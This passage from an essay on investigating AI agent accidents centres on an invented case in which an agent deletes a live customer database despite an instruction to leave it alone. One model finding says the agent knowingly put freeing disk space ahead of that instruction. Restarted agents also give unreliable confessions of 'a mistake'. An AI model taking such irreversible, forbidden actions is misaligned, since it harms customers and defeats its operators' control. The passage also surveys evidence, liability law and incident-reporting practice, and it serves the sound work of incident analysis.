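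The estimate depends mostly on the 0.05, the chance that an ignorant agent would write such a line. If that chance were 20 per cent, the estimate would fall to 75 per cent. The engineer can get a better figure by staging accidents in which she controls what the agent can know, for example by giving some runs a false label for the database, and counting how often the line appears. The estimate also depends on the starting point. With the original 0.05, someone who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that the agent knew would end at 57 per cent. She should therefore publish the two rates along with the result, so that readers can redo the calculation from their own starting points.

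### Why twenty confessions are not twenty witnesses

If the engineer restarts the agent twenty times and it confesses each time, she might raise the ratio of 1.125 to the twentieth power. That gives about 10.5, and an estimate of 91 per cent. Twenty confessions that are each nearly worthless as evidence would then be as persuasive as the line of reasoning.

The multiplication is wrong because it assumes that the confessions are independent, given whether the agent knew. Every session runs the same weights on the same restored text, so anything that makes the model confess falsely, such as a gap in the log followed by missing customer data, affects all of them. Repeating the question measures only how consistently this model confesses when it reads this log, so she learns almost nothing about the original run from another confession.

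There is a standard formula for how many independent items a set of *N* equally correlated ones is worth, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applied this to small models that had to guess quantities. Two guesses by the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty guesses were worth about 1.1 independent ones. The problem of shared errors also applies to explaining an accident, though the exact figure wouldn't carry over because guessing quantities is a very different task.

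Using other models as judges helps, but less than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), even a unanimous verdict from ten different models provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. It's unclear how much it helps to use models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, agreed more often when both were wrong. The other two studies found that belonging to the same family made little or no clear difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models share more errors, so better models won't necessarily provide better independent evidence.

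All of these models would be reading the same log. The engineer would do better to look for a second record, such as the host's list of network addresses, which a different company's software wrote at the time.

### Who bears the cost of a gap

Someone must decide how high a probability has to be to support a finding. In most civil cases, claimants must show that their version is more likely than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The confession in the example would meet the civil standard by itself, because 53 per cent is more than 50. That's absurd, because almost all of the 53 per cent comes from the starting assumption of even odds.

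The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a similar point in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In his example, a thousand people are at a rodeo and only 499 paid, so the chance that any given spectator got in without paying is 50.1 per cent. Hardly anyone thinks the organisers should therefore win a case against a spectator picked at random. The case seems to lack evidence about that particular spectator. A confession that the agent would have made anyway has much the same weakness.

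Some decisions need less evidence than others. If setting up separate accounts for the agent and the clean-up script takes an afternoon, the company should do it even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that the confusion between them mattered.

In court, a gap in the evidence normally hurts whoever has to prove the point. The missing forty minutes would weaken the company's case if it sued the agent's developer, or a customer's case if the customer sued the company. Courts sometimes correct for this by drawing an adverse inference, an assumption that the missing evidence would have counted against the party responsible for its absence.

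In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) governs what a judge can do when a party loses electronic records. EDRM's *Rule 37* reprints the 2015 version with the drafting committee's note. The rule applies when a party should have kept the records for actual or expected litigation but lost them because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge can presume that the lost records were unfavourable, or tell the jury that it may do so, only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them.

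Even gross carelessness isn't enough to infer that lost records were damaging. The committee reasoned that records lost through negligence could have favoured either party. People are much more likely to destroy a log on purpose if it is damaging, so deliberate destruction is evidence of what the log contained. A careless engineer is about as likely to lose a helpful log as a damaging one, so the likelihood ratio for a careless loss is about 1.

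The rule also doesn't apply to information lost before the duty to preserve arose. In the invented case, the unsaved batch of log entries probably vanished before anyone could have expected a lawsuit. But the engineer overwrote the old to-do list by restarting the agent after she had seen that the customer data were gone, when a lawsuit was arguably foreseeable. If she was merely careless, a court could order measures to remedy any harm to the other side, but it couldn't presume that the list was unfavorable to her side.

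### The European rules on defective products

The European Union does more to help claimants who lack records. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old product liability rules for products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but they don't have to prove what the software or its maker knew. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

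Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

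Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that never kept a log seems to have nothing to disclose. A claimant would then probably have to rely on the provision about complexity, which still requires some evidence that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company in the invented case couldn't recover its own loss under the Directive, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. A customer whose family photographs were in the database might have a claim.

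### Liability whatever the system knew

Other cases also depend on what a company did, with no inquiry into whether its software acted knowingly. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for them within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after the journey, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

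In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The airline had provided no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, but the tribunal could reach these findings without it.

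The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada was best placed to show what the reduced fare would have been but produced nothing, so the tribunal drew an adverse inference and accepted Moffatt's figure of 380 dollars each way when calculating damages. Unlike in cases under Rule 37(e), there was no suggestion that Air Canada had lost the information.

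Hedley (2024), in a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described the case as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The decision is weak authority for harder cases, such as an agent that does something its operator had taken care to forbid.

California has dealt with part of the problem by statute. AB 316, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes. The law doesn't make defendants automatically liable, since they can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone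 else was partly at fault.

What the agent knew can therefore be relevant indirectly. If earlier incidents showed that this agent often recognised a rule and broke it anyway, the developer would struggle to call the next breach unforeseeable. The inquiry is still about what the developer could have foreseen, much as the majority in *Quoine* looked to the programmer's knowledge.

### Presuming the worst when nobody kept logs

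Under these American and European rules, a developer that keeps no logs may be better off than one that keeps them and has to hand them over. The obvious remedy is to presume the worst whenever a developer has no log of its agent's conduct, since the developer can easily record a run and the person harmed can't. A milder presumption, such as that the product had an ordinary defect, might not be enough. A developer whose log showed its agent knowingly breaking rules would rather lose the log and accept that presumption.

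The committee's point about negligence counts against this. A missing log might well have cleared the agent, and the developer may have had a good reason for not keeping one, such as a hospital's demand that it retain no patient data. The party blamed may never have had the decisive record. A small company that builds its agent on another firm's model may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning, and would be penalised for the provider's choice.

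These objections are much stronger against a presumption about knowledge than against one about payment. If someone has to bear an unexplained loss, there is a good case that it should be the party that could have kept the records, as long as that party is allowed to rebut the presumption with other evidence. But the missing log doesn't show that the agent recognised the live database. An engineer who treats a presumption of knowledge as a fact may retrain the agent to respect rules when a clearer label would have been enough. So a report can state that the developer must pay because it kept no log, but it shouldn't conclude from the missing log that the agent acted knowingly.

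### Probable causes and early reports

Accident investigators have long reported what they don't know alongside what they do. The US National Transportation Safety Board states a "probable cause" for an accident, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier to be frank about doubt. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, the Board found in its 2000 report that the probable cause was an explosion of fuel vapour in the centre wing tank. It couldn't determine with certainty what had ignited the vapour, but it named a short circuit outside the tank as the most likely of the sources it had evaluated.

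Sometimes the evidence doesn't support even a probable cause. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board. Malaysia's investigators concluded in 2018 that the plane had probably turned back under manual control, but they couldn't determine why it disappeared or rule out interference by a third party. They still made recommendations, including on tracking aircraft, because those didn't depend on knowing who had been flying.

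Ezell and colleagues adapt this kind of thinking to AI agents by separating system factors (such as training or the harness), contextual factors (such as a misleading file) and cognitive errors. They divide cognitive errors into failures to notice something, understand it, choose well and carry out the choice, without assuming that an agent thinks as people do. An investigator may not be able to tell whether the agent failed to notice the word "live" or noticed it and chose badly, but she can still find that the database host showed the name without a warning and that the harness saved its log too rarely.

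Regulators often require a report before anyone has reached a finding. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, so a developer that retrained its model straight after an accident without telling them could break the law.

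The law that postponed the AI Act's logging duties also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems (Council of the EU, 2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to providers of those systems, so its incident-reporting duty is probably delayed in practice too. Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the delayed duties when the change was still a provisional deal. Providers can already work from the draft guidance and reporting template announced in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that some reports will go to the Commission's AI Office, mainly where the same provider made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it.

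None of these deadlines requires the provider to decide what its system knew, and an early report shouldn't try. Anthropic gave a first account of what its models had believed and had to correct it about a month later. An early report can quote the reasoning text, describe it as what the model wrote, and leave out any claim about what the model believed until someone has tested that claim.

### Two model findings for the deleted database

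In the first version, the engineer has recovered the full request that the harness sent at 2.51, which covers the missing forty minutes.

> The agent deleted the customer database, `live_14`, at 2.30. The command appears in the harness's request of 2.51 and in the database host's log. The deletion breached the instruction of 2.00 to leave customer data alone. No later message changed that instruction, and it was still in the model's context at 2.30. The agent very probably knew that `live_14` was the customer database and that its instructions ruled out deleting it. In its reasoning at 2.29, it mentioned both facts and gave the disk space as its reason to go ahead. In 100 re-runs from 2.25, the agent deleted the database 80 times. When a line in the listing described `live_14` as live customer data, it did so 75 times, so a clearer label would probably not have prevented the deletion. The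 probable cause is that the agent put freeing space ahead of the instruction, but why it did so is undetermined. Whether it knew that the loss would be permanent is also undetermined, because it wrote nothing about backups. These findings do not rely on the restarted agent's statement, "I made a mistake".

In the second version, nobody has found the request of 2.51 or any other copy of the missing text.

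> A command deleted the customer database at 2.30, according to the database host's log. It came from an account that the agent shares with a scheduled clean-up script, and the records do not show which of them issued it. If the agent did, it breached the 2.00 instruction to leave customer data alone, unless a message in the missing period changed that instruction. What the agent knew at 2.30 is undetermined, because its log has no entries from 2.10 to 2.50 and nobody has recovered the text the model was working from. The gap is not evidence of either a knowing act or an honest mistake. The cause of the deletion is also undetermined, and the remaining explanations are a mistake by the agent, a knowing breach by the agent, and a fault in the clean-up script. In 14 of 20 sessions, a restarted agent said that it had made a mistake, but it said the same in 12 of 20 sessions about an afternoon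 when nothing had gone wrong. The engineer searched the company's server, the nightly backup and the monitoring service over the two days after the deletion. The database host is still looking for the network address behind the command, and the company will reopen this finding if the host identifies the machine. The clean-up script now has its own account, and the harness now saves each log entry before it runs the next command.
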